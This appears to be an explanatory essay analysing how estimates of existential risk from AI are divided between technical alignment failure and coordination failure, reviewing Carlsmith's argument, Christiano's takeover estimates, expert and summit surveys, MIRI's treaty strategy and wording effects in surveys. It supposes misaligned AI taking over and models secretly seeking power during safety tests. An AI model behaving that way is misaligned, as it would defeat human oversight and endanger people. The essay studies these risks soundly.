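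Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so they produce shares that add up to 100%. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment would get 31% each, timelines and high-impact failures about 15% each, incentives 8% and catastrophe 2%. But these are shares of the reduction from 100% to 5.1%, so the steps that lower the probability of disaster most get the largest shares. Somebody certain that alignment is very difficult would put 100% on that step, and its share would be zero. The shares divide up the reasons for optimism, so they don't tell a funder how much of the risk is technical.

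The arithmetic also assumes that changing one step leaves the others unchanged. Suppose alignment could be difficult in two equally likely ways, a mild one with a 20% chance of leading to disempowerment and a severe one with a 60% chance. The average is Carlsmith's 40%. Research that solved only the mild version would halve the probability that alignment is difficult, but the remaining cases would all be severe, and the total would fall only to 3.9%. A remedy's value therefore depends on which cases it solves, which a single probability per step can't show.

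The chain also covers only part of AI risk. Carlsmith left out scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, so coordination failures matter in his argument only where they lead to the release of misaligned systems. The gap between Bensinger's two questions leaves out the same scenarios. Lifland's answers give a rough idea of how much this omits, at least for one person. He put 30% on Carlsmith's scenario and 35–40% on an existential catastrophe involving AI in any way.

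### Do long chains produce low numbers?

Some critics think that splitting a claim into many steps biases the final estimate downwards, a mistake that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI, named the "multiple-stage fallacy". People may be reluctant to give any step more than, say, 90%. With that limit, a person who is nearly certain of disaster can't get above 73% with three steps or 53% with six. People may also fail to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they judge a later one. Anyone who expects a competent response to AI accidents should revise that view on learning that accidents have already done a trillion dollars of damage, but it is hard to make that revision when the damage is only imagined.

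Some reviewers' answers fit this worry. In the comments on the published reviews, Ben Garfinkel was surprised that his probabilities for the steps multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He was open to the idea that the long chain of steps had lowered the figure. Daniel Kokotajlo's probabilities multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall, partly to allow for the multiple-stage fallacy. The superforecasters' medians for the steps multiply to about 0.2%, against the 1% they gave for the whole argument. This gap is weaker evidence, because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of people's products.

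Carlsmith accepted that the bias might exist but didn't think it was a reason to stop splitting claims up. A direct guess can hide how many separate things must go wrong, and some events require many conditions. As a check, he rewrote the argument in three steps, with 65% for timelines, 35% for alignment difficulty and 20% for everything after that, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak reassurance, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps. He also agreed that a catastrophe could happen without every step being true, for example if someone built these agents out of curiosity and not because of strong incentives. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

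Nate Soares of MIRI raised a deeper objection, which was that Carlsmith had the requirements on the wrong side. Carlsmith's chain treats disaster as the outcome that needs many things to happen, so humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't. Soares thought survival was the outcome with many requirements. If humanity must get five things right, each with an 80% chance given the others, it survives only 33% of the time. Carlsmith did write a version that estimates the chance of safety instead of doom, and it gave 95%. But that version simply reverses each step, so safety still needs only one of them to go well, and Soares's objection remains unanswered. A long chain lowers the probability of the outcome at its end, and choosing that outcome is a judgement about how fragile civilisation is.

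### Personal estimates with a split

A few people have published a total risk estimate together with its parts. In 2023, for example, Paul Christiano listed his guesses about what would happen within ten years of humanity building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. These are separate outcomes, so their probabilities can be added, unlike those of steps in a chain.

| Outcome | Probability |
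|---|---|
| AI systems that humans built take over | 15% |
| Those systems don't take over, but smarter AI that they build does | 7% |
| Most humans die for other reasons, such as more destructive wars or terrorism | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments | 15% |
| **Total** | **46%** |

Takeover accounts for 22 of the 46 points, a little under half. Christiano warned that the numbers had about half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% the next. Like the scenarios in the 2020 survey, his estimates are for outcomes, not causes.

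In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that if nobody made any effort to avoid a takeover, he would put the chance that systems built by humans take over at about 50%, rather than 15%. The 35-point difference is the reduction he expected from all such efforts together, including research, company policies and laws. He doubted that "no effort" was a coherent scenario, and found voluntary measures hard to separate from regulation. Asked how much worse things would look if every alignment researcher quit, he said his estimates had little to do with any research then under way, because it was so unclear how hard the problem was.

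One person in that discussion proposed splitting the estimate into two factors: the chance of disaster if governance is absent or ineffective, and the chance that governance is inadequate. They put the first at 95% or more and found the second much harder to estimate. Because their technical estimate was almost fixed, every change in their overall view came from the governance factor. The risk they described could be classed as almost entirely technical, since they thought disaster was the default, or almost entirely a matter of governance, since they thought only radical social change would avert it. Christiano disagreed with them about the engineering and gave 50% for the same sort of question.

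Christiano's near-term estimates have since risen sharply. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) estimated a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control within one year and 15% within three. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by November he thought the risk over the coming year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that he put the three-year risk at nearly 50% if the AI companies took no proactive steps.

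The 35-point difference between Christiano's 15% in September and his 50% in November partly reflects a change of mind, since his one-year figure had more than doubled in between, so it can't all be attributed to precautions. The precautions also involve both technical work and coordination. In September he expected humanity to lose control of any superintelligence built without more robust alignment, and thought that only domestic and international coordination could bring the risk down to an acceptable level.

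A chain can also put technical and social conditions in separate steps. *My P(doom) is 17.42%*, a 2026 forum post, uses eleven reassuring claims, among them that aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem and that solving it will bring peace. A year earlier, the same eleven claims had given about 37.5%. The author thought this far too high and adjusted it to 3.38% to account for biases and for factors the model had missed. That adjustment divided the total by about eleven, which changed the estimate more than almost any individual step, and there is no way to tell whether it applies to the technical steps or the social ones.

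### A tool for mapping pathways

In May 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, published a website where anyone can build an estimate of this kind. The team wanted a structure that people with very different views could share (Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, 2026, *We made a map of the doom debate*). The user chooses an event, such as human extinction, and a period, such as 30 years. A tree then divides possible worlds into branches that don't overlap, and the user sets the chance that our world falls in each branch and the chance of disaster if it does.

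The tool multiplies the two probabilities on each branch and adds the results. Suppose a user is sure that AI makes catastrophe more likely. They give a 60% probability to multipolar worlds, where the danger comes from many AI systems, and a 10% chance of disaster in those worlds. They give the other 40% to worlds where the danger comes from one dominant system, with a 20% chance of disaster. The total risk is 6% + 8% = 14%, and multipolar worlds account for 43% of it. Halving the danger in multipolar worlds would cut the total only to 11%.

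However, the branches don't correspond to technical and coordination failure. The multipolar branch, as the team explains in a second post on the map, includes AI systems that fight each other, AI systems that conspire against humanity, and human paranoia about other countries' AI. The single-system branch includes an AI that puts dangerous weapons in the hands of a rogue nation. It then divides by whether the AI understands what an existential catastrophe is and whether it expects to cause one, which separates deliberate harm from blunders. While building the tree, the team came to think it much more likely that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI would cause a disaster by mistake.

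Its most useful features help locate disagreements. A sensitivity analysis calculates how much a small change in each number would move the total. Another feature calculates how much closer two people's totals would be if one accepted the other's answer on a single branch. Sometimes this moves the totals further apart. If A is more pessimistic than B on every branch but one, adopting B's answer on that branch raises A's total even further above B's. Applied to the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, the same method would show that Carlsmith and Aschenbrenner differ only on timelines, disempowerment and catastrophe.

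Herrington and colleagues included ready-made worldviews for prominent figures, but these aren't survey data, because an AI generated them from public statements and the people concerned haven't endorsed them. Readers noticed that the tree has no branch for the speed of AI progress or for how governments respond. One wrote that their own estimate depended mostly on whether countries would agree to a strong enough ban and on how hard alignment is. Users can't enter either directly, although these two questions would do the most to help the map separate coordination failure from technical failure.

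## What researchers want done, as indirect evidence

The only survey in which researchers divided the overall risk of catastrophe among scenarios is now six years old. People looking for something newer often turn to surveys of priorities, in which researchers say where more money or effort should go. They infer that specialists who want more work on governance and less on alignment must see bad governance as the bigger danger.

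That reasoning treats a priority as a probability. The value of the next dollar spent on a risk is roughly the probability of the disaster, times how bad it would be, times the fraction of the risk the dollar would remove. That fraction depends on how much others already spend and how hard the problem is. When people choose their own work, it also depends on what they are good at.

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, collected reasons why people who care about the far future now worry more about a small group of humans seizing extreme power with AI, and less about AI seizing it. Some reasons concern the size of the risks. For example, AI systems turned out to understand human wishes better than many expected, and American institutions look weaker. Another is that more people now work on alignment, so an additional person may add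 less. Hutchinson also listed causes that could have changed people's minds without justifying the change, such as the turmoil on OpenAI's board, which vividly showed the ambitions of people in the industry. Warning about concentrated power also wins allies who find extinction implausible.

In a comment, the philosopher William MacAskill attributed part of the shift to neglect. He guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities devote 10 to 100 times more money and labour, adjusted for quality, to AI safety than to preventing extreme concentration of human power.

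A ratio like that can reverse a funder's priorities. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI and a 4% chance of a takeover by people using AI, and considers them equally bad. Others already spend $100 million a year on preventing the first and $5 million on preventing the second. If each doubling of spending removes a tenth of the risk it targets, another $5 million would reduce the risk of AI takeover by about 0.15 percentage points, or the risk of human takeover by 0.4 points. The funder should therefore spend the money on preventing human takeover, even though they consider it five times less likely.

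In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) had 53 specialists rate the importance and tractability of technical research areas from a list of 105. Respondents scored importance by how far they agreed that solving an area's core problems, and putting the solutions to use, would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. They scored tractability by whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Eight areas came out as highly important but not tractable on that budget, including protecting the supply chain for AI hardware and software, and eliciting a model's knowledge. A list of good uses for $10 million would leave these areas out, and a reader who saw only that list could wrongly conclude that the experts didn't think they mattered much.

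The averages are rough, since some areas had only three or four raters. The survey also covered no governance work, so it can't show whether the experts would have preferred it. Respondents had to assume that somebody would use the solutions, so an expert who expects companies to ignore a safeguard could still rate the research behind it as very important.

### The 2026 Summit on Existential Security

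The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed attendees before the event, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The organisers asked them how likely it was that, before 2100, humanity would either die out or suffer "permanent human disempowerment". The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

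The question doesn't mention AI or a cause. One respondent attributed most of their probability to the effects of technological progress, such as a nuclear war following the collapse of civilisation. Another described both a coordination failure and a technical one, saying that somebody will build superintelligence because of competition between companies and countries, and that they couldn't see how humans would keep control of it.

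The term "disempowerment" was also ambiguous. One person didn't count a future without humans like today's as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it. It is unclear whether a permanent dictatorship counts, since a very small number of humans would still be in charge.

Respondents most wanted the field to work on AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state. The organisers asked whether, "on the current margin", the community tackling existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to various risks, with answers from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more work on it. Work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-term future good and not merely to avoid disaster, averaged +0.51. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14.

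The lean against work on misaligned AI is small. If all 59 people answered, it comes to a net eight points, so four people changing "less" to "more" would have brought the average to zero. It came almost entirely from people with longer timelines. The organisers defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards less.

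People with shorter timelines also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, so their answers may partly reflect a greater fear of misaligned AI. But the correlation was weak (−0.25), with timelines accounting for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 might think misaligned AI is just as dangerous but expect the researchers already working on it to have enough time.

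The organisers also asked which of 14 sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and respondents could pick up to three. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% picked technical AI safety research, which ranked tenth.

On a quick reading, then, 59 leaders of the field think that the problem is mostly political. Their comments make this doubtful, because several gave reasons that have little to do with how likely each disaster is:

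- One had rated every issue as extremely important and answered mainly according to which seemed most neglected.
- One wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it.
- One wanted more on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find it easier to understand.
- One thought the answer depended heavily on who was giving the money and how.

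Human takeover doesn't fit neatly under coordination failure. In the usual scenario, a small group uses an AI that obeys it to seize power. Better cooperation among everyone else might stop the group, but so might technical work, such as safeguards that make an AI refuse to help with a coup.

### Objections to the Summit survey

One critic argued that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular set of views, and that influential people in that circle had written widely read memos promoting work on human takeover. The organisers had put those memos on the reading list. The critic thought that polling the same people and reporting that AI safety leaders agree would mostly amplify what the circle already believed, and guessed that this circle represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

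An organiser accepted that the event selected for certain views, and that some attendees took the survey after reading the agenda and the memos. He thought the effect was smaller than the critic implied. The organisers had highlighted some memos at the start but soon ordered the memos by attendees' votes, and attendees voted heavily for those on the risks from aligned AI. He thought many attendees had probably answered before reading any memos or seeing the full agenda, though he didn't have complete data on that.

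The vote shows that the attendees' interest was real, but it doesn't address the complaint about who attended. Another critic listed five groups outside the dominant circle, including MIRI, the campaigners for a pause and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The worry about concentrated power does extend beyond the Summit, since the 2026 Delphi panel chose power centralisation second most often when naming its top concerns.

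The critic also objected to the word "margin". Some people might have taken the question to be about whether each area should grow, and voted for nearly everything. Others might have imagined a fixed budget, where more for one area means less for another. A respondent might think that misaligned AI is the biggest danger but already gets most of the money, and that human takeover gets too little. On the growth reading, they could answer +1 for both. With a fixed budget, they would answer +1 for human takeover and −1 for misaligned AI. An average of −0.14 could come from a mixture of the two readings, even if nobody doubted the danger of misaligned AI. The organiser's reply addressed the selection of attendees and the memos, but not this objection.

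Respondents may answer a different question even when the intended one is explained. Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, asked readers whether, at the margin, work on AI "s-risks" (futures with suffering on a vast scale) is more important than work on existential risk. They explained in a footnote that they meant where the next dollar is best spent, not which area matters more overall. One reader still answered by discussing whether a future in which humanity survives is worth having, and never mentioned what a dollar would achieve.

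MacAskill ran his own survey at the same Summit. He asked people to rank nine causes as if they were assigning a highly capable person who could work productively on any of them. That wording removes the respondent's own skills from the ranking, but not how neglected each cause is. Concentration of human power came first and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Only 16 people responded, and he suspected they weren't typical. Still, it would be hard to guess from the −0.14 alone that attendees at the same event ranked misaligned AI so high.

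### Fifty-three goals for AI governance

In October and November 2022, the think tank Rethink Priorities ran a larger survey, commissioned by Open Philanthropy. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* went to 229 people whom Rethink Priorities believed to be knowledgeable about AI governance from a longtermist point of view, and 107 (47%) replied. Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 "intermediate goals", which are more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular project. Rethink Priorities gave developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines as a parallel from global health.

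The same people also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, predicted when transformative AI would arrive, and described their "theory of victory", their main plan for how humanity could plausibly get good long-term outcomes. Because the same respondents answered all these questions, an analyst could in principle check whether people who think the risk is high want different things from people who think it is low. This can't be done by comparing one survey's priorities with another's estimates.

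The findings are not openly published. Rethink Priorities at first shared them only with people who requested access, and later let anyone with the link open the folder, on condition that they follow its policy on sharing the information. The public description of the questions still shows why the answers are limited evidence about the causes of AI risk. Respondents estimated the total risk without splitting it by cause. They also judged 53 goals for AI governance, but even strong support for all of them wouldn't show that respondents preferred governance to alignment research, or that they blamed bad governance for most of the danger.

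### Seventeen interviews

McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, came closer to asking about causes and remedies together. McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, and the research organisation FAR AI published the results. McLean asked them whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and, if so, how it would most likely happen. McLean also asked them to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, and to say what the community had done.

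| Answer | Raised it in support | Explicitly disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| **How a catastrophe could happen** | | |
| Misaligned AI takes over | 7 | 2 |
| Companies develop AI recklessly or without enough care | 4 | – |
| **What prevented it** | | |
| Technical solutions | 8 | – |
| Regulation | 7 | 2 |
| A safety mindset and safety tools spread among developers | 6 | – |
| Fundamental science of AI | 4 | – |
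| Slowing AI development | 3 | 1 |

The 17 people mentioned the five kinds of prevention 28 times in total, because many gave more than one. A count of seven means that at least seven people held a view and thought it worth raising, but the other ten didn't necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. McLean also warned that the sample may not be representative. He had invited people from MIRI, but none was available.

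The tie between misaligned takeover and regulation, at seven each, is easy to misread because the regulation people most often proposed was itself a defence against misaligned AI. It would require new models to pass safety tests before release, and those tests might catch a model that was secretly seeking power. The proposal also depended on technical work to invent the tests. Five of the eight people who favoured technical solutions concentrated on tests of this kind, which companies could use voluntarily or regulators could enforce.

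The question about prevention resembles a removal question, but it asks which remedy succeeded, given that one did. The remedy for a problem that hardly anyone can solve will rarely be the answer, even if that problem accounts for most of the danger. Suppose 100 futures would end in catastrophe without the AI safety community, 90 because alignment is very hard and 10 because of reckless racing. If technical research prevents two of the 90 catastrophes and regulation prevents five of the 10, regulation accounts for five of the seven successes. Someone who believed this should answer "regulation" even though they think 90% of the danger comes from the difficulty of alignment.

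For some interviewees the priority did match the probability. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of extreme, permanent inequality at about 5%. She wanted to speed up the development of open-source AI so that elites wouldn't control the technology. Ben Cottier, however, favoured buying time for a technical reason. He wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly, and thought researchers would need time to try many approaches. A list of priorities would still put his answer under slowing down AI, which is a matter of coordination.

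Respondents' tastes can bias priorities in the other direction. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, accused people in the field of persuading themselves that the work they enjoy is the best way to save the world. Three interviewees thought the field had historically underrated public outreach and policy, and Jamie Bernardi attributed this partly to mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to solve coordination problems. If they are right, much of the older enthusiasm for technical research came from people who liked mathematics or had given up on politics, and it would be weak evidence about whether technical failure was the main danger.

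### Wanting a treaty because alignment is hard

MIRI's change of strategy is a good test of whether people who want more governance work must think the risk is mainly a coordination problem. MIRI worked on the theory of alignment from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. By the end of 2020 its leaders thought that programme had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research (MIRI, 2024). Its main policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

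At the Summit, a person with these priorities would presumably have picked advocacy, policy and China–US relations, but not technical research. Anyone relying on the inference would then count that person as blaming coordination failure.

MIRI's stated diagnosis is the opposite. It considered the situation dire primarily because humanity understood far less about how to align smarter-than-human systems than it was likely to need. It turned to policy because it had lost some hope of a technical solution in time, and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it expected. MIRI still thought policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan it knew of looked worse.

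This fits Bensinger's 2021 survey, in which MIRI's staff saw far more danger from a lack of research than people at the other named employers did. MIRI is now one of the most vocal advocates of a treaty.

A rough calculation shows how both views can be reasonable. Suppose someone gives misaligned AI an 80% chance of destroying humanity. They think that doubling the alignment budget would lower this by one percentage point, and that a treaty campaign has a 3% chance of success but would remove nearly all the risk if it worked. The campaign would lower the risk by about 2.4 points in expectation, so they should choose it even though all 80 points come from misaligned AI.

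The inference is partly right about MIRI, since someone who thinks a treaty would prevent the catastrophe should give a high answer to a removal question about coordination. But MIRI wants the halt to last until humanity's knowledge has drastically changed, which implies that having this knowledge now would also prevent the catastrophe. These catastrophes therefore belong with the seven imagined futures that either remedy could have saved. A question about priorities shows only which remedy the respondent thinks people are more likely to deliver.

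MIRI's announcement also includes a disagreement that has little to do with the size of the risk. Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, agreed that the organization could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought its greater comparative advantage in the longer term was research. She wanted technical work that would support regulation, such as safety standards, and thought influencing decision-makers at AI companies was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A survey of priorities might have put her and the chief executive in opposing groups.

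MIRI has kept to the strategy. Its *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* sets out a research agenda whose favoured scenario begins with building the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI internationally, and leads to a coordinated halt. In its June newsletter, *Announcing* (2026), MIRI urged readers to ask their political representatives to support a halt. It also quoted Anthropic's view that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI so that "societal structures and alignment research" could keep up. Someone who agrees with Anthropic might be worried about either technical failure or coordination failure.

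The same applies to support for a full treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal written for MIRI by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists the dangers that many experts associate with building superintelligence too early: extinction caused by a misaligned system, geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious people. A respondent who asks for such an agreement could have any of these in mind.

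## How wording and answer format change the result

Most of the surveys described so far put the same questions to everyone, so nobody can tell how much the answers depended on the wording. AI Impacts has tested the effect of wording by giving randomly chosen respondents different versions of a question. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, and 2,778 replied. Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

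The general version asked respondents how likely they thought it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity, or disempower it in a way that was about as lasting and serious. The control version replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The hundred-year version added a time limit to the general one. The means come from the preprint *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

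| Version | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Hundred-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The control version describes a narrower event than the general one. If people die out because they can't control AI, then AI advances have caused their extinction. A war fought with obedient AI weapons could also cause extinction, but that would count only under the general version. So the control version can't be more probable, yet its median was twice as high.

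Using these answers to divide the risk by cause gives a negative probability for catastrophes that don't involve loss of control. The general probability should equal the probability of a catastrophe through loss of control plus the probability of every other AI catastrophe. With the means above, 16.2% = 19.4% + x, so x, which covers war, misuse and competition between obedient systems, is −3.2%.

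Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment should make the groups' opinions similar, apart from chance. The standard error of the difference between the two means is about 1.2 points, so chance alone would produce a gap as large as 3.2 points in fewer than one in a hundred surveys. The 2022 survey had the same reversal, with medians of 5% and 10% and means of 15.7% and 20.5%.

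Psychologists have deliberately produced this reversal in an experiment. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people within the year, and asked others how likely it was that an earthquake in California would cause such a flood. The average estimate was 2.2% for any such flood and 3.1% for one caused by an earthquake. A flood that kills 1,000 people seems more plausible when the question gives a cause. The phrase "human inability to control" AI probably has the same effect on researchers who can't easily picture how AI would wipe anyone out.

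Some respondents may also have read the control version as a conditional, and estimated how likely extinction would be if people couldn't control AI. That is a different probability, and it could reasonably be higher.

Answers to the hundred-year version were slightly lower than answers to the general one, as consistency requires. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that the three versions can be combined. If one group puts the risk within a century at 5% or more, and another puts a more specific version of the risk at 5% or more, then the whole population presumably puts the general risk at 5% or more. This holds if people's beliefs are consistent. But the median for the control version was 10%, so by the same argument the general risk should be at least 10%, and the people who were asked the general question gave a median of 5%.

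The same survey also asked 1,345 people how much concern eleven AI scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Deepfakes and other false information ranked first for "extreme concern". A catastrophe from a powerful system with badly set goals ranked seventh, and systems with the wrong goals reducing humans' role in decisions ranked tenth. So answers to one question implied that extinction from loss of control was more likely than extinction from AI of any kind, while answers to the other ranked loss of control below biased hiring software. The two questions measure different things, because a scenario can deserve concern for being likely or for being terrible, and Grace and colleagues write that the answers can't show which people meant.

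### The critics and Katja Grace's reply

Several AI researchers objected to asking such questions at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. He disliked having to assume that someone will eventually build machines that outperform people at every task. That assumption comes from a separate question about the long-run effects of such machines and isn't in the three extinction questions.

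Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey and complained that it asked about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. The control version does briefly specify a mechanism, and it drew higher estimates. A fuller description might have made people more sceptical or raised the estimates further.

Other critics worried about who answered the survey. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face noted that it left out conferences on AI and ethics, and guessed that junior people were more likely to reply. Grace and colleagues found, however, that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies the effective altruism movement, described discomfort among researchers with the influence of the movement, which provides some of AI Impacts' funding.

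Grace told the magazine that it is important to know whether most AI researchers take existential risk seriously, and that at least one survey should ask. In her FAQ, she adds that the invitation didn't mention risk and that 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end. The medians would still be 5% if the missing people were all among the least worried. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so people with a special interest in the danger can't explain that figure.

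This is a good answer to the objection that worried people were overrepresented in the survey, but it doesn't help with the reversal. Grace lists experts' inconsistency across wordings among the survey's most serious limitations. She also points out that "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "permanent and severe disempowerment".

The same inconsistency affects forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists framing and selection among the main weaknesses of expert surveys. In the 2023 survey, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would beat humans at every task by 2047 and at every occupation by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

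### What a list does to probabilities

In a survey about causes, the list of causes offered is part of the wording. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested the effect of leaving causes off the list. They showed people a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each reason would account for. Some people saw six kinds of fault, such as a flat battery, and a seventh branch for all other problems. Others saw a diagram with three of the six removed, so the share they gave to "all other problems" should have grown to include the missing faults.

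| Diagram | Share given to "all other problems" | Share it should have had |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 8% | – |
| Without the starting system, ignition and vandalism | 14% | 47% |
| Without the battery, fuel system and other engine faults | 23% | 61% |

The last column adds the 8% to the shares that the people with the full diagram gave to the missing branches. People with a shortened diagram moved some of the missing probability into "all other problems" but spread most of it over the causes they could see. Experienced car mechanics made the same mistake.

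Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, examined what happens when a list describes one cause in more detail. They asked Stanford students to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a given cause. Students who judged "natural causes" as a single category gave it 58%. Others judged heart disease (22%), cancer (18%) and other natural causes (33%) separately, which adds up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the single estimate was 32% and the parts added up to 53%. Splitting a category into parts raised both estimates, which moved the first closer to the true figure of about 92% and the second much further from the true figure of about 8%.

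They explained this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions, not to events. In their theory, each description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), which reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

If A consists of two parts, A₁ and A₂, then s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂), where s is the support people give to a description. This is because naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. A description that names more causes can therefore get more support, even though the event is the same.

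The 2026 Delphi panel rated 24 risks one at a time. According to Tversky and Koehler's theory, its probabilities would probably add up to too high a total even if the risk categories didn't overlap.

In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, Fox and Clemen (2005) argued that forgotten causes can't fully account for what happens with shortened fault trees, and proposed a simpler additional explanation. They suggested that people begin by giving every option on a list an equal share, then adjust towards what they believe but stop too soon. The resulting bias is called partition dependence. Across five studies, they found it both with lists of separate events and with numerical questions whose possible values were divided into bands. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

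The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains a rough test of their idea. Respondents got one of the extinction questions and were also asked to divide 100% among five long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". An equal split would give each effect 20%, while an equal split on a question about extinction alone would give 50%. If people drift towards equal shares, the five-way question should draw lower estimates of disaster, and it did, with a mean of 9% against 16.2% for the general extinction question.

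That comparison is stronger evidence for Fox and Clemen than it might seem, because the five-way question told respondents to assume that someone had built the machines, and its "extremely bad" option covers more than extinction. Both differences should have raised the answer. But the median was 5% for both questions, so the format seems to matter mainly for people with high estimates. The means were also much closer in the 2022 survey, at 14% and 15.7%.

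### Percentages or odds

The largest recorded effect of answer format comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the chances of global disasters. Williams describes a public survey run alongside the tournament, mostly of college graduates from the UK and the US.

When these graduates answered in percentages, their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then filled in the blank in "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower. In the tournament, the median expert put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, a far smaller difference than the one between the two answer formats.

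In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one reader asked whether high estimates of AI risk are merely a product of the percentage scale. A staff member, speaking personally, replied that the size of the effect of answer format had surprised them all, but that it was probably weaker in the tournament because most experts arrived with considered views and superforecasters are used to handling probabilities. The reader accepted this but noted that an effect of six orders of magnitude could be much weaker and still matter. If the odds format lowered the experts' estimates only a thousandfold, 6% would become 0.006%.

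The cause of the drop is also unclear, since the second group got both a new format and a set of examples. One commenter blamed the examples and suggested a test in which some people would answer in odds after seeing common events, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), and others would answer in percentages after seeing rare ones. In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Institute listed better ways to ask about very small probabilities as a subject for future research.

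Grace doubts that the result undermines her survey. She argues that a researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to write a whole number would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many others gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they also meant something tiny. As far as she knew, nobody else had observed the effect. She adds that if thinking about rare events really lowered people's estimates so much, those who had thought hardest about advanced AI should give the lowest numbers, but they give similar or slightly higher ones. This last point is weaker than the others, since people who find the danger plausible are more likely to spend time thinking about it.

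The answer format could change the estimated split between causes as well as the total risk. Suppose someone thinks that a misaligned system has a 1-in-100 chance of destroying humanity and that competition between obedient systems has a 1-in-10,000 chance. If they answer in odds, they can record that 100-to-1 ratio. If they answer in whole percentages, the first is 1% and the second has to be 0% or 1%, which makes it look either impossible or as likely as the first.

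### Did the 2020 list produce its own result?

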